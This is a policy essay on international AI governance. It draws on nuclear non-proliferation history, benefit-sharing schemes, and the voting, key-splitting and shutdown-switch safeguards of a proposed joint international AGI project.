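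In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. The NPT deserves some of the credit, but how much is unclear because many countries never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally's. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz reports, argue that the NPT became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Unlike the Baruch Plan, which would have restrained the two rivals themselves, the NPT mainly restrained other countries.

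Under the NPT, governments declare where their nuclear material is and how much they have. Inspectors measure it, check the layout of plants and leave surveillance equipment behind (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Secret plants are harder to find, and the IAEA depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to detect them. A formally neutral inspectorate therefore relies on the satellites and spies of a few powerful members.

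Early IAEA inspections concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite regular inspections. Governments discovered this after the 1991 Gulf War and created a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which makes it easier for the IAEA to inspect suspicious sites. Baker found no known major failures where that agreement applies. This record is encouraging, but few countries are known to have tried to cheat under the stronger rules, and the record would not include cheating that went undetected.

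### India and A. Q. Khan

India misused help that other governments had knowingly given. Canada supplied a research reactor that started up in 1960, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but the deal included no IAEA inspections. Indian engineers built their own plant to extract the plutonium that formed in the reactor's fuel, and in May 1974 India used some of it in a nuclear test.

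India described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. This sounded less absurd then than it does now, because both superpowers had been studying the use of nuclear explosives to dig canals and reach natural gas. India had also never joined the NPT. Its promise of peaceful use was too vague to enforce, and nobody had the right to check it. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common limits to sales.

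Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, a consortium that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium for power stations. The centrifuges enriched uranium by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. Khan worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner and gained access to the designs while helping to translate documents. In late 1975 he returned to Pakistan with designs and the names of companies that made the parts.

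The consortium's three governments could not take back the stolen designs. Pakistan used them in its weapons programme, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Limiting membership to three friendly governments had not prevented the theft, because the thief worked for a supplier. But Pakistan still needed roughly a decade to turn the designs into enough enriched uranium for a bomb. A thief with enough chips would face no such delay in using stolen model weights.

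### Does civilian aid spread weapons?

Most countries that receive peaceful nuclear help never build weapons, so we can't infer from the Indian case how often such help leads to them. In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) looked for a general pattern in more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, comparing countries year by year and allowing for differences such as wealth, industrial capacity and security threats. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists, was associated with a higher risk.

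The effect of nuclear aid was large in proportion but small in absolute terms, because few countries start a weapons programme in any year. In an invented example, aid might raise a country's yearly chance of starting one fivefold, from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. No programme would start in the other 995 cases, so a supplier helping one country for a year could reasonably call the aid safe. Over 30 years and 50 recipients, the same increase would mean about six extra weapons programmes.

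In a reply, Christoph Bluth and others (2010) disputed that the correlation showed cause and effect. Countries might seek aid because they already want a bomb. Suppose ten countries out of 100 secretly want nuclear weapons, and nine of them sign up for civilian help, as do 45 of the other 90. Then 17% of the recipients want a bomb but only 2% of the rest do, even though the aid did not make any country want one. Looking only at agreements signed before a weapons programme began doesn't fully solve this problem, because a government may plan a programme years before starting it.

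Military threats create a similar difficulty. A threatened country has more reason to want a bomb, and a friendly supplier may offer it reactors to strengthen the friendship. A statistical model can account for threats researchers can measure, such as past armed disputes, but not for everything leaders fear. Researchers also disagree about which kind of aid matters. Matthew Kroenig, who contributed to the reply, had found separately that countries were more likely to acquire weapons after receiving "sensitive" help, such as bomb designs or uranium enrichment plants.

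In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied technical aid from the IAEA, which ranges from cancer treatment to uranium processing. They found that aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps for producing and handling reactor fuel, was a substantial and statistically significant factor in countries' decisions to pursue weapons since 1972. Such aid would plausibly matter more than help with X-rays, but a government that already wanted a bomb would also ask for it, so the finding does not rule out reverse causation.

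Civilian nuclear aid can also make recipients less likely to build weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller argued that a nuclear power industry makes secret weapons work easier to detect and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Together, the studies make a stronger case for withholding the most sensitive technology than for withholding all aid. For AI, they suggest that the kind of technology a country receives matters more than the amount.

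### A fuel bank without an enrichment plant

Countries that run nuclear power stations have a legitimate reason to want their own enrichment plants, because a foreign supplier might cut off their fuel for political reasons. But the centrifuges in these plants can also make material for bombs. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3% to 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. A country that can enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it for weapons by running it through the centrifuges for longer.

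The IAEA's fuel bank in eastern Kazakhstan lets countries buy reactor fuel without building centrifuges to enrich uranium themselves. The investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million on condition that governments added another $100 million, which they did. The bank opened at a metals plant in 2017 and received its uranium two years later. It holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to fill one large reactor. A country can buy from it at the market price if politics has interrupted its normal supply, it cannot get fuel elsewhere, and it is in good standing with IAEA inspectors. Buyers do not have to give up their right to enrich uranium.

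The fuel is a private good, since only one reactor can burn it. But the assurance of supply is closer to a club good, because many countries can rely on one stock as long as few need it at once. If 30 countries each had an independent 1% chance of losing their supply in a given year, the chance that two or more would need the bank in the same year would be about 4%. A crisis that cut off several countries together would put much more strain on the bank.

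No country drew on the IAEA's fuel bank in its first five years. That might mean the bank has reassured people, or only that the ordinary market works well. A government that distrusts the IAEA's leading members will probably still want its own enrichment plant, and Iran continued to enrich uranium after the bank opened. The fuel could also give a country a head start on making weapons-grade uranium, but only if it has centrifuges. By the standard formula, enriching uranium to 4.5% takes about 70% of the work of reaching 90%.

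Hosted access to AI works on a similar principle, and distillation can leak capabilities in a similar way. But a reactor can run for a year or more on fuel delivered before a dispute, whereas a host can switch off a model within hours. An AI version of the fuel bank would therefore have to guarantee continued service as well as an initial supply.

### Which lessons apply to AI?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering early attempts at control, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many of them reject a direct copy of the IAEA, but Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful. It offers ideas such as deterrence, examples of approaches that have failed, and evidence that governments sometimes seriously consider radical proposals. Even a failed proposal can show that governments were willing to consider it, but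 it is weak evidence that a similar one would succeed.

The biggest obstacle to using nuclear-style inspections for AI is that people can copy models. If a plant's records show that 100 kilograms of plutonium should remain and inspectors find 92, the missing 8 kilograms may be enough for a bomb. If a thief copies model weights, the original files remain, so an inspector who counts them will find nothing missing. The lesson of Khan's theft therefore applies even more strongly to AI. Hatz also describes Toby Ord's (2022) conclusion, drawn from Soviet spying on the American bomb project, that even wartime security would not keep AI rivals far behind.

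AI chips resemble uranium in that each can be in only one place. Their supply is also more concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of items with both civilian and military uses has between six and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Several proposals build on this, including "Chips for Peace", which is named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. But chips emit no detectable radiation, and controlling them does little about models that people can already download and run.

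AI is also general-purpose. An inspector can measure the difference between reactor fuel and bomb fuel, but the same AI model can serve peaceful and military ends. India was able to dispute what its promise about nuclear technology covered, and a similar promise about AI would be far easier to dispute. It would also be of little use without some right to check what members do. Refusing AI aid altogether would harm poor countries more than refusing them reactors did, because AI has so many ordinary uses.

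Private ownership is a smaller difference between AI and nuclear technology than it first appears. In 1946 the US government owned the plants it was offering to hand over, while companies now own most advanced AI and will lobby against giving it up. But the IAEA has long inspected privately owned power stations, and governments can regulate companies if they want to. Their willingness is the harder problem. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country that can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. The two superpowers agreed on the NPT after more warheads had stopped being of much use to them, and AI rivals may never reach a similar point.

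The 1946 dispute over who should go first arose from bargaining rather than the physics of uranium, so it is likely to recur with AI. If the United States asked China to reveal its data centres before offering to limit American AI development, China would have the same reason to refuse as the Soviet Union did. Smaller, simultaneous steps would reduce the risk to each side, though they would not deter a leader determined to build the technology anyway.

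Baker is more optimistic about inspections than many of the writers Hatz reviews. If researchers develop ways to check AI chips without exposing their owners' secrets, Baker expects the remaining problems to be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, so Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI and giving it powers that governments can expand quickly. The weak nuclear system had time to improve because the secret weapons programmes it missed all ended or came to light before they produced a bomb. An AI developer that evaded early inspections, however, might finish and copy its model before anyone noticed.

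## Safeguards on access to shared AI

The same general-purpose AI model may help a nurse, a farmer and a hacker. Anyone who wants to share its benefits without giving dangerous abilities to everyone has to decide what to share and how much control to keep afterwards.

### Who is entitled to benefit

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from transformative technologies. It begins with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors learned of a similar tool only in 1723. In 1959 a Volvo engineer designed the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free.

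The comparison with seat belts is a strong argument against hoarding the benefits of AI, but a weaker one for releasing every powerful model, because a powerful model can do far more harm than a seat belt if misused.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments, based on human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of where a person is born, humanity's shared store of knowledge, and injustice in the global economy. They accept that none is enough alone. The human-rights argument, for example, is strong where people lack food or medicine, but it no longer applies once basic needs are met. It also leaves unclear whether the duty falls on governments or on companies.

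The claim sets a demanding standard because it requires that people actually benefit, not just that they have the opportunity. A free chatbot does not benefit the two billion people without internet access. But a claim to benefit from a technology is different from a right to govern it or own a copy, so a country could receive its share through hosted services or money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer no detailed plan, but they expect a mix of methods, including open release and free services.

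### Computing power, access or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things that countries and companies could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds.

Development resources include chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. The first to benefit from sharing them are developers in the receiving country, who can build systems for local languages and needs. Sharing is expensive because chips and experts are rival goods. A country with chips but no engineers also gains little, and the people it trains can leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022, so richer countries were benefiting from education that India had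 helped to pay for.

This option reduces dependence the most, since people learn to build systems for themselves. It also carries the greatest risk of misuse, because people can use the same resources to build a dangerous model. If it creates more competitors at the frontier, they may all feel pressure to cut safety testing.

Giving countries access to finished systems reaches more people sooner, because the receiving country doesn't have to develop anything. But the price can still exclude some people. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, more than a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as streaming services do, but customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price.

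The owner of a hosted model can limit free-riding and some misuse by refusing service, but users then depend on the owner's goodwill. If the owner shares the weights, users no longer need permission, but the owner can no longer exclude anyone who misuses the model or contributes nothing.

Money is the most flexible option, because a government can spend it on clinics or roads if those would help more than AI. Giving money does not directly add any dangerous capability. Companies and taxpayers in rich countries bear the cost, and each donor has a reason to leave the giving to others. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

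Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, before they know which of them will have to pay. Promising a fifth of annual profits above $1 trillion costs a company nothing today. If its profits reached $1.5 trillion, it would owe $100 billion a year and would have a strong incentive to escape the promise. OpenAI began with a similar limit on investors' returns, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the limit to attract more investment. The promise would therefore need to be legally binding from the start.

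Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with options that have large potential benefits and little risk. They want more funding for digital infrastructure in poorer countries, since only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. An internet cable is useful to a country even if AI proves less useful than expected, and it helps people use whichever company's models are best. Dennis and colleagues also favour support for narrow AI applications in fields such as health care and farming, which raise fewer worries about misuse than general-purpose systems do.

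### What a provider can enforce after release

The mechanisms for sharing AI differ in how much control they leave the provider once other people are using the technology.

| Mechanism | Can the provider still enforce limits? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with user checks | Yes, by closing accounts or changing the model | Attackers can pose as honest users |
| Staged release | Yes, until the weights are public | Early users may miss problems |
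| Model built for one purpose | No, but a model with few other abilities needs fewer limits | Less useful, and some narrow models are dangerous |
| Subsidised compute | Yes for cloud services, hardly for delivered chips | Costly, and the provider must monitor use |
| Licence conditions | Only against people and firms that courts can reach | Criminals ignore them |

Hosted access can be stricter for riskier uses. Anyone might get help with school mathematics, while a user who wants to design viruses might have to prove that they work at a registered laboratory. Such checks can shut out honest users in countries where many people lack identity papers or credit cards. A local university or health ministry could vouch for its staff, though a ministry could also refuse to vouch for its critics.

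In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a small group first, then to larger ones if no serious problem appears. Larger groups are more likely to expose rare problems. If one user in 1,000 would stumble on a way around the safeguards, a trial with 100 users has about a 10% chance of including such a person, while a trial with 5,000 has about a 99% chance. The developer must also notice what that person found. It can return to a smaller group as long as the model is hosted, but it cannot recall the weights once they are public.

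The early stages of a release tend to favour the developer's own country. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners in June 2026, a hospital in Ghana had no way to become a partner. A shared project could reserve places at every stage for hospitals and security teams in countries without AI companies. In a policy brief for the G20, Open Future recommended common standards for disclosing weights safely. These standards could specify the evidence a developer needs before the final, irreversible stage.

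A model built for one purpose can be safe to give away if it can do little else. A small model trained only on chest X-rays can't write malicious software, whatever anyone does to it. But a general chatbot that its developer has adapted for medicine still has its other abilities, and a user with the weights can restore access to them. A narrow purpose may itself be dangerous, as with a model that predicts which changes would make a virus spread faster.

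The size of a compute grant limits what the recipient can do with it. Training a frontier model on 20,000 chips for 90 days takes about 43 million chip-hours. A research group's grant of 100,000 chip-hours is about 0.2% of that. This is enough to adapt a small model to a local language, but it might also be enough to remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are already public. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify the work run on their computers to detect risky training. A donor who gives away chips has no such control unless manufacturers can build reliable controls into the hardware, which would need much more research.

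Licence conditions work better against free-riding than against misuse. A court can make a large company pay for commercial use because it can identify the company and seize its assets. Licence conditions are less likely to deter an anonymous attacker who already intends to break more serious laws.

### Sharing in exchange for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a technology race between countries in which the winner gains most of the reward but everyone bears the risks. In the model, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the pact out of self-interest, because the leader can stop sharing if the laggard starts racing, and the laggard can start racing if the leader stops sharing.

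When the rewards of coming first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. In an invented example of one way this could happen, the leader loses 3 units a year in sales and secrecy by sharing, however much it shares.

| Laggard's position | Value of racing to the laggard | Cost of that race to the leader | Value of shared discoveries to the laggard | Result |
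|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 1 | 2 | 6 | The leader will not share |
| Some way behind | 5 | 8 | 6 | The pact holds |
| Close behind | 9 | 12 | 4 | The laggard races |

If the laggard is far behind, it poses too little threat for the leader to give up 3 units a year to avoid a race. If the laggard is close behind, the leader would give up more than that, but it can't offer enough to stop the laggard from racing, because the laggard has a good chance of winning and already has most of the leader's discoveries.

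The pact can also fail if the shared discoveries help with the forbidden technology. Suppose the laggard in the middle row uses them to improve its chances, raising the value of racing from 5 units to 7. It then prefers racing to the pact, which gives it 6 units. This is a serious problem for AI, because help with ordinary programming also helps in building more powerful models.

Each side must also be able to tell whether the other is keeping its promise. If the leader could detect secret training only after two years, the laggard could receive two years of shared discoveries while still racing.

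Hosted access suits such a pact better than published knowledge because a leader can withdraw hosted models after a breach, but can't take back a training method that engineers have learned. However, if the laggard closes its own programme in return for hosted access, its threat to resume racing weakens every year, and the leader may eventually be better off if it stops sharing. The laggard could keep any payments in money or chips even if that happened.

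### Chips for Peace

Stafford and Trager's pact is between two rivals. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a bargain for a larger group, led by the United States and its democratic allies. He models it on Eisenhower's offer of peaceful nuclear technology. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and restrict non-participants' access to chips and other inputs to stop them undercutting the rules.

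The three commitments depend on one another. Without domestic regulation, members would be asking others to accept limits that their own companies ignored. Outsiders would have little reason to join if members kept the benefits to themselves. And if outsiders could buy as many chips as they liked, a careless developer could move abroad.

The limits on inputs would give the group only temporary control. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a dangerous model today, and a country outside the group can obtain only $100 million worth of compute. If costs fell at the rate Ho and colleagues cite, that country could train the model in two years. The group would have to use those years to prepare defences and persuade more countries to join.

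A scheme for sharing AI would also need a way to deliver the benefits, such as the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023. This partnership of governments and companies would be much like Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines on behalf of poor countries. The Collaborative could buy access from AI developers or pay them to build systems for people underserved by the market.

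Ho and colleagues suggest offering membership in the Collaborative to countries that adopt stricter regulation or restrict military AI. Membership could also make falling behind less frightening, because a country that lost the race would still have good AI. The Collaborative might use its models to repair flaws in essential infrastructure before attackers find them.

A buyer representing 60 countries could sign contracts with several developers, so that no single company could end the service. That protection would be much weaker if all the developers were under the same government's authority. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access is the main obstacle for many poor societies, which may need schools, electricity and local businesses before AI is of much use to them.

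### Do such bargains entrench inequality?

Critics fear that rich countries would use these arrangements to preserve their lead. Dennis and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a country could buy chips worth 10 units of benefit on the open market. Leading states ban the sale, then offer the country chips worth 6 units if it supports their policies. They can call this benefit sharing, although the country is 4 units worse off than before the ban.

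Inspections and monitoring can have a similar effect. A country may have to let foreigners see how it uses shared computers, while the supplying countries accept no equivalent check.

Critics can cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has unequal rules for nuclear and non-nuclear members, as a precedent. According to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, most scholars and policymakers want some non-proliferation regime, but they disagree about whether the existing one has done more harm than good.

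Advice to the US government gives further grounds for suspicion. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for a system that sorts countries into tiers for chip exports, and recommended treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better and using chips as leverage in deals with undecided states. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, recommended helping other countries to use AI applications partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". Those countries could gain a lot from the applications, but the policy would succeed, in part, by making them less likely to build advanced AI of their own.

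Defenders of such bargains can reply that the world without them is also unequal. The leading countries would still own most of the chips, and poor countries would still be exposed to cyberattacks and engineered diseases that they could do little to resist. This is a good argument for a bargain that leaves poor countries better off than they would be without it, but it doesn't justify one that first takes something away from them.

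The worst feature of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that it reserves its privileges for countries that tested a weapon before 1967, so no other country can ever qualify. An AI group could avoid this by publishing its safety requirements and giving the same top-tier access to any country that met them, however late. The founders would have to meet the requirements too, and a country would need a way to appeal if the group rejected it for political reasons. Poorer members would also need a say in changing the rules, which depends on how members divide votes.

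### Certifying AI as a digital public good

The UN's definition of a digital public good sets more conditions than the economist's definition of a public good. These include having an open licence, helping with the UN's development goals, complying with privacy law and being designed to avoid harm. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and an Indian think tank set up in 2019, keeps a register of products that qualify.

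At the start of 2026 the register of digital public goods had 241 entries, mostly ordinary software. No AI system had gained full recognition, and only a few were under review. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong et al., 2026), a United Nations University report, gives several reasons for this. Developers often can't or won't disclose their training data, reading a model's code doesn't reveal how it will behave, and much of the harm depends on how people use the model later.

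Stinckwich and colleagues propose ten changes. They would describe how open a model is using an existing scale, the Model Openness Framework, which records whether a developer has released the weights, code, data and documentation. They would also let developers restrict access to sensitive data, such as medical records, as long as an accountable institution manages it.

One proposal is that any system a public service will use should come with evidence of its limits, its safeguards and its performance in local languages. Another is a published list of who is responsible for updates, complaints and compensation. There are also proposals for public computing centres and for local organisations able to test models, without which a ministry would have to trust the developer.

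Certification requires an open licence, which excludes any model that its owner only hosts and could therefore withdraw if it proved dangerous. Certified models can't be recalled, so the evidence available before release matters most. The Alliance could remove a harmful model from its register, and funders could stop paying for it, but copies would remain in use. Stinckwich and colleagues' proposal to tie funding to regular reports would at least give public agencies a reason to stop using a model that performed badly.

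Some developers try to prevent misuse with licences that forbid harmful uses. An expert group advising the Alliance recommended rejecting such licences because they were not enforceable enough. The recommendation was sensible, since accepting these licences could give users a false sense of safety. However, as Stinckwich and colleagues acknowledge, rejecting them leaves the problem of later misuse unsolved.

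Free-riding on shared AI is a maintenance problem. Using a model doesn't wear it out, but its information goes out of date and people discover flaws. Several people whom Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed feared that nobody would maintain the systems everyone used. One official pointed out that a truly global good has no national government supporting it. Public computing centres could lower the cost of maintenance, but somebody would still have to employ the maintainers.

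Stinckwich and colleagues based their proposals on a literature review, interviews and a survey of only 37 people, so the detailed differences they report between groups are tentative. The proposals do not bind the Alliance or governments.

### A medical model, hosted or handed over

Suppose a company offers a country free use of a model that helps nurses in 1,000 rural clinics diagnose illnesses. The company could host the model abroad or give the health ministry the weights.

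Hosted use is easier to start because the ministry needs no chips and few engineers. The company can correct a dangerous error in every clinic on the same day. But the service fails whenever the internet does, and patients' records leave the country. Those records could be valuable for training new models, so unless the contract forbids that use, the country is giving the company data in exchange for the "free" service. The company can also change the model after the ministry has tested it.

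With the weights, the ministry can keep records in the country and run the model in areas without an internet connection, if it puts suitable computers there. It can also adapt the model to local patients and languages. Most clinical datasets come from a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, so a model may be less accurate for people elsewhere. One official told Stinckwich and colleagues that an AI system that didn't work in Khmer would be useless to Cambodians. But the ministry would be responsible for finding errors and installing fixes, and an adaptation that improved the model's Khmer could make its medical advice worse.

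The choice between using a hosted model and running the weights locally depends heavily on how likely the company, or its government, is to cut off the service. Suppose the model is worth 10 units a year to the country either way, and hosted use is free while running the weights costs 4 units a year. If a sudden cut-off would cause a loss of 20 units through disrupted care and emergency replacement, hosted use is better as long as the chance of a cut-off is below 20% a year, because the expected loss is then less than 4 units.

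That calculation can change as the clinics come to rely on the model, since after several years they may have stopped training nurses to work without it. If a cut-off would then cause a loss of 80 units, hosted use is better only when the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 5%. An offer that was good for the country when it accepted can therefore become bad under the same terms.

The ministry could reduce this risk by using the hosted model and keeping the weights of a smaller diagnostic model as a backup. Suppose the backup costs 1 unit a year to maintain and reduces the loss from a cut-off from 80 units to 20. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is 10%, hosted use alone is worth 2 units a year, running the full model's weights is worth 6, and hosted use with a backup is worth 7. A contract requiring six months' notice before withdrawal would also help, but the company might be unable to honour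 it if its government ordered an immediate suspension.

The backup is also safer for everyone else if it can only diagnose common illnesses. If the full model is a general model with extra medical training, handing over its weights gives the ministry much more than a medical tool. A thief who copied the weights from a poorly guarded government computer could use the model's other abilities, and neither the ministry nor the company could get the copy back. If the full model is narrow and harmless, that objection doesn't apply, and the company could give the weights to every country that wanted them.

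## Safeguards on control of a joint project

Limits on access work only if whoever controls the model can be trusted to apply them. In a joint project, several governments share control, and each needs some protection from the others. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published with a plain-English draft treaty, is specific enough to test. It combines voting rules with technical barriers against a member that ignores the vote.

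### How the votes add up

MacAskill gives the United States 52% of the project's equity. The eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) share 15%. He reserves 10% for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

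Votes are proportional to equity, and most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, can pass them alone. Major decisions, including those on the model's basic aims, its deployment and the release of its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

If every share carries a vote, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points of the vote and the support of five other founders, making six out of nine, to pass a major decision. If all eight other founders support it, it has 67%, which is just enough. If one founder with an average share refuses, the total falls to 65.1%, and the United States needs a supporter outside the group.

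The count of founders gives the allies more power than their small shares suggest, because any four of them can block a major decision. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which MacAskill includes for their role in making chips, could together block one. The other five founders already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and if they vote together, they need the support of only one chip country.

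But companies and individuals who buy equity receive profits and no votes. It is unclear whether the 10% reserve carries votes. The draft ties votes to equity, but it lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership, and countries can be in good standing without being members. MacAskill does not work out how this affects the American position, but the figures follow from the equity split.

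| Shares that vote | American share of the votes | Extra equity needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 10% reserve | 57.8% | 8 points |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | None |
| Neither the reserve nor the 23% | 77.6% | None |

The last two rows apply if companies bought the whole 23%. They also apply on the project's first day, when those shares are unsold and nobody can vote them. In both cases the United States alone has two thirds of the votes, and only the count of founders limits its control.

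That count appears in MacAskill's summary of the plan but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision. Amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so under the draft the United States could set the AI's basic aims on its own and then remove any safeguard it disliked. This is probably an oversight, since MacAskill warns that the plan is "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". One extra sentence in the treaty would correct it.

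Another possible correction is to require major decisions to have the support of two thirds of all equity, including shares that nobody can vote. But if the reserve didn't vote, the United States would initially need 14.7 of the other founders' 15 points, so a single founder of average size could veto every major decision.

The list of major decisions also needs work, because the draft does not define "deploy". If the word covers only release to customers, the United States could decide by simple majority to use a new model inside the project to design its successor. That could affect the balance of power more than any product launch. The project's safety policy, which needs two thirds of the votes, could close this gap if it covered internal use.

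Countries outside the founding group would have little say even if the reserve carried voting rights. Half of it is split equally among countries and half according to population. If every country qualified, India, the most populous, would receive about 0.9% of the equity, too little for a seat on the governing board, which requires more than 1% of the investment.

### Nine parts of a key

Voting rules do not stop a member that is willing to break the treaty. MacAskill therefore proposes, if technically feasible, encrypting the model weights and dividing them among the nine founders so that six must agree to unlock them.

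Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a key in this way. In a simpler case, any two of three members can unlock a file. The key is the height at which a straight line starts, say 7, and the line rises by 3 with each step. The members receive its heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line and trace it back to 7. One member alone learns nothing about the key, because a line from any starting height could pass through that member's point. A scheme that requires six of nine members uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

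Any six of the nine founders could together unlock a stored copy of the model's weights. A thief who broke into five governments' vaults would still be unable to read them. The United States could not open a copy alone, but the other eight founders could open one without it. The project could survive if three founders lost their parts or refused to use them, but if four did, nobody could unlock the model.

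The arrangement protects a model in storage much better than one in use. Chips have to read the weights to compute an answer, so a host that seizes a data centre while the model is running has a working model for as long as it keeps the machines on. Some chips can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, but a government that holds the chips has a better chance of defeating this encryption than a remote hacker. The members could split each running model across several countries so that no site held all of it, but the model would then be slow because data would have to cross borders to produce each word.

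Thieves would also target the running model. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. By that standard, none could "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", let alone foreign governments. Companies have had two years to improve since then. A project with data centres in nine countries would have to bring every centre to the highest levels, because a thief could steal the model from the least secure one.

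### Switches and sites

A shutdown switch could help if the host already has a running model, a case encryption doesn't cover. MacAskill would give the leaders of every founding member access to switches for the project's data centres. How well this works depends on how many leaders are needed to use a switch.

If any single founder can shut the project down, one founder can paralyse it by mistake, after being hacked, or to win a concession. If each of the nine founders independently has a 2% chance of doing this each year, the chance that at least one does is about 17%. Requiring three founders to act together lowers the yearly chance of such a shutdown to less than 0.1%.

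The stricter rule is less reliable in a real emergency. Suppose the United States seizes its data centres, and each of the other eight founders independently has a 50% chance of responding. At least one will almost certainly act, but the chance that three or more do is 86%. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) mentions a similar device for private AI companies, in which a set number of parties out of a larger group could disable critical hardware remotely. Three out of nine seems a reasonable starting point, since members would soon disconnect the switch if it caused a false alarm every few years.

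A host could also cut the cable that carries the shutdown signal. The chips should therefore be designed to stop unless they receive new permission every day, so that cutting the cable turns them off. This safeguard fails if the host has secretly altered the chips, or if the host or anyone else has copied the weights to machines outside the project. The other members would want their own engineers on the site to guard against both.

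MacAskill proposes placing half the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, which would give the other members a fallback. If the United States seized its half, the other eight countries could unlock the weights and continue with theirs. If those eight had equal shares, any one that seized its own site would gain only about 6% of the total.

The design therefore protects best against defection by the smaller hosts and least against defection by the United States, which is the case MacAskill has in mind. The US government could also take over commercial data centres on its territory, which would leave it with well over half.

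None of these devices helps much against a member that blocks every decision. Only the United States could do that, since nothing passes without its votes, and neither a key nor a switch can force it to vote yes. The other members could threaten to carry on without it, using their parts of the key and their half of the chips. It would be simpler to agree in advance what happens when members reach no decision. For example, an urgent security repair could go ahead unless members voted to stop it, while releasing a model's weights would require a vote in favour.

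Members could test much of this before depending on it. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies that would start with a pilot project, expand according to the results, and later absorb the remaining projects. During the pilot, members could find out whether the switches work while they still had their own AI programmes. They would learn less about whether the host would respect the switches once the project had something worth seizing.

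### Alternatives to a single project

MacAskill's safeguards are all meant to restrain a host that the plan makes powerful. Other proposals divide power differently from the start. The table compares the dangers of free-riding, misuse and monopolisation under three of these proposals and under a joint project.

| Proposal | Free-riding | Misuse | Monopolisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of non-profit laboratories | Worse, because countries that don't pay are protected too | Worse, because more sites hold advanced models | Better, because no host has the only advanced AI |
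| Private companies open to foreign investors | Better for development, because investors pay; worse for safety work | Similar with one company, worse with several in a race | Mixed, because profits spread but the host keeps its legal power |
| Publicly funded open models | Worse, because anyone can use them without paying | Worse once the models are strong | Better, because nobody can withdraw them |

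### Bengio's network of laboratories

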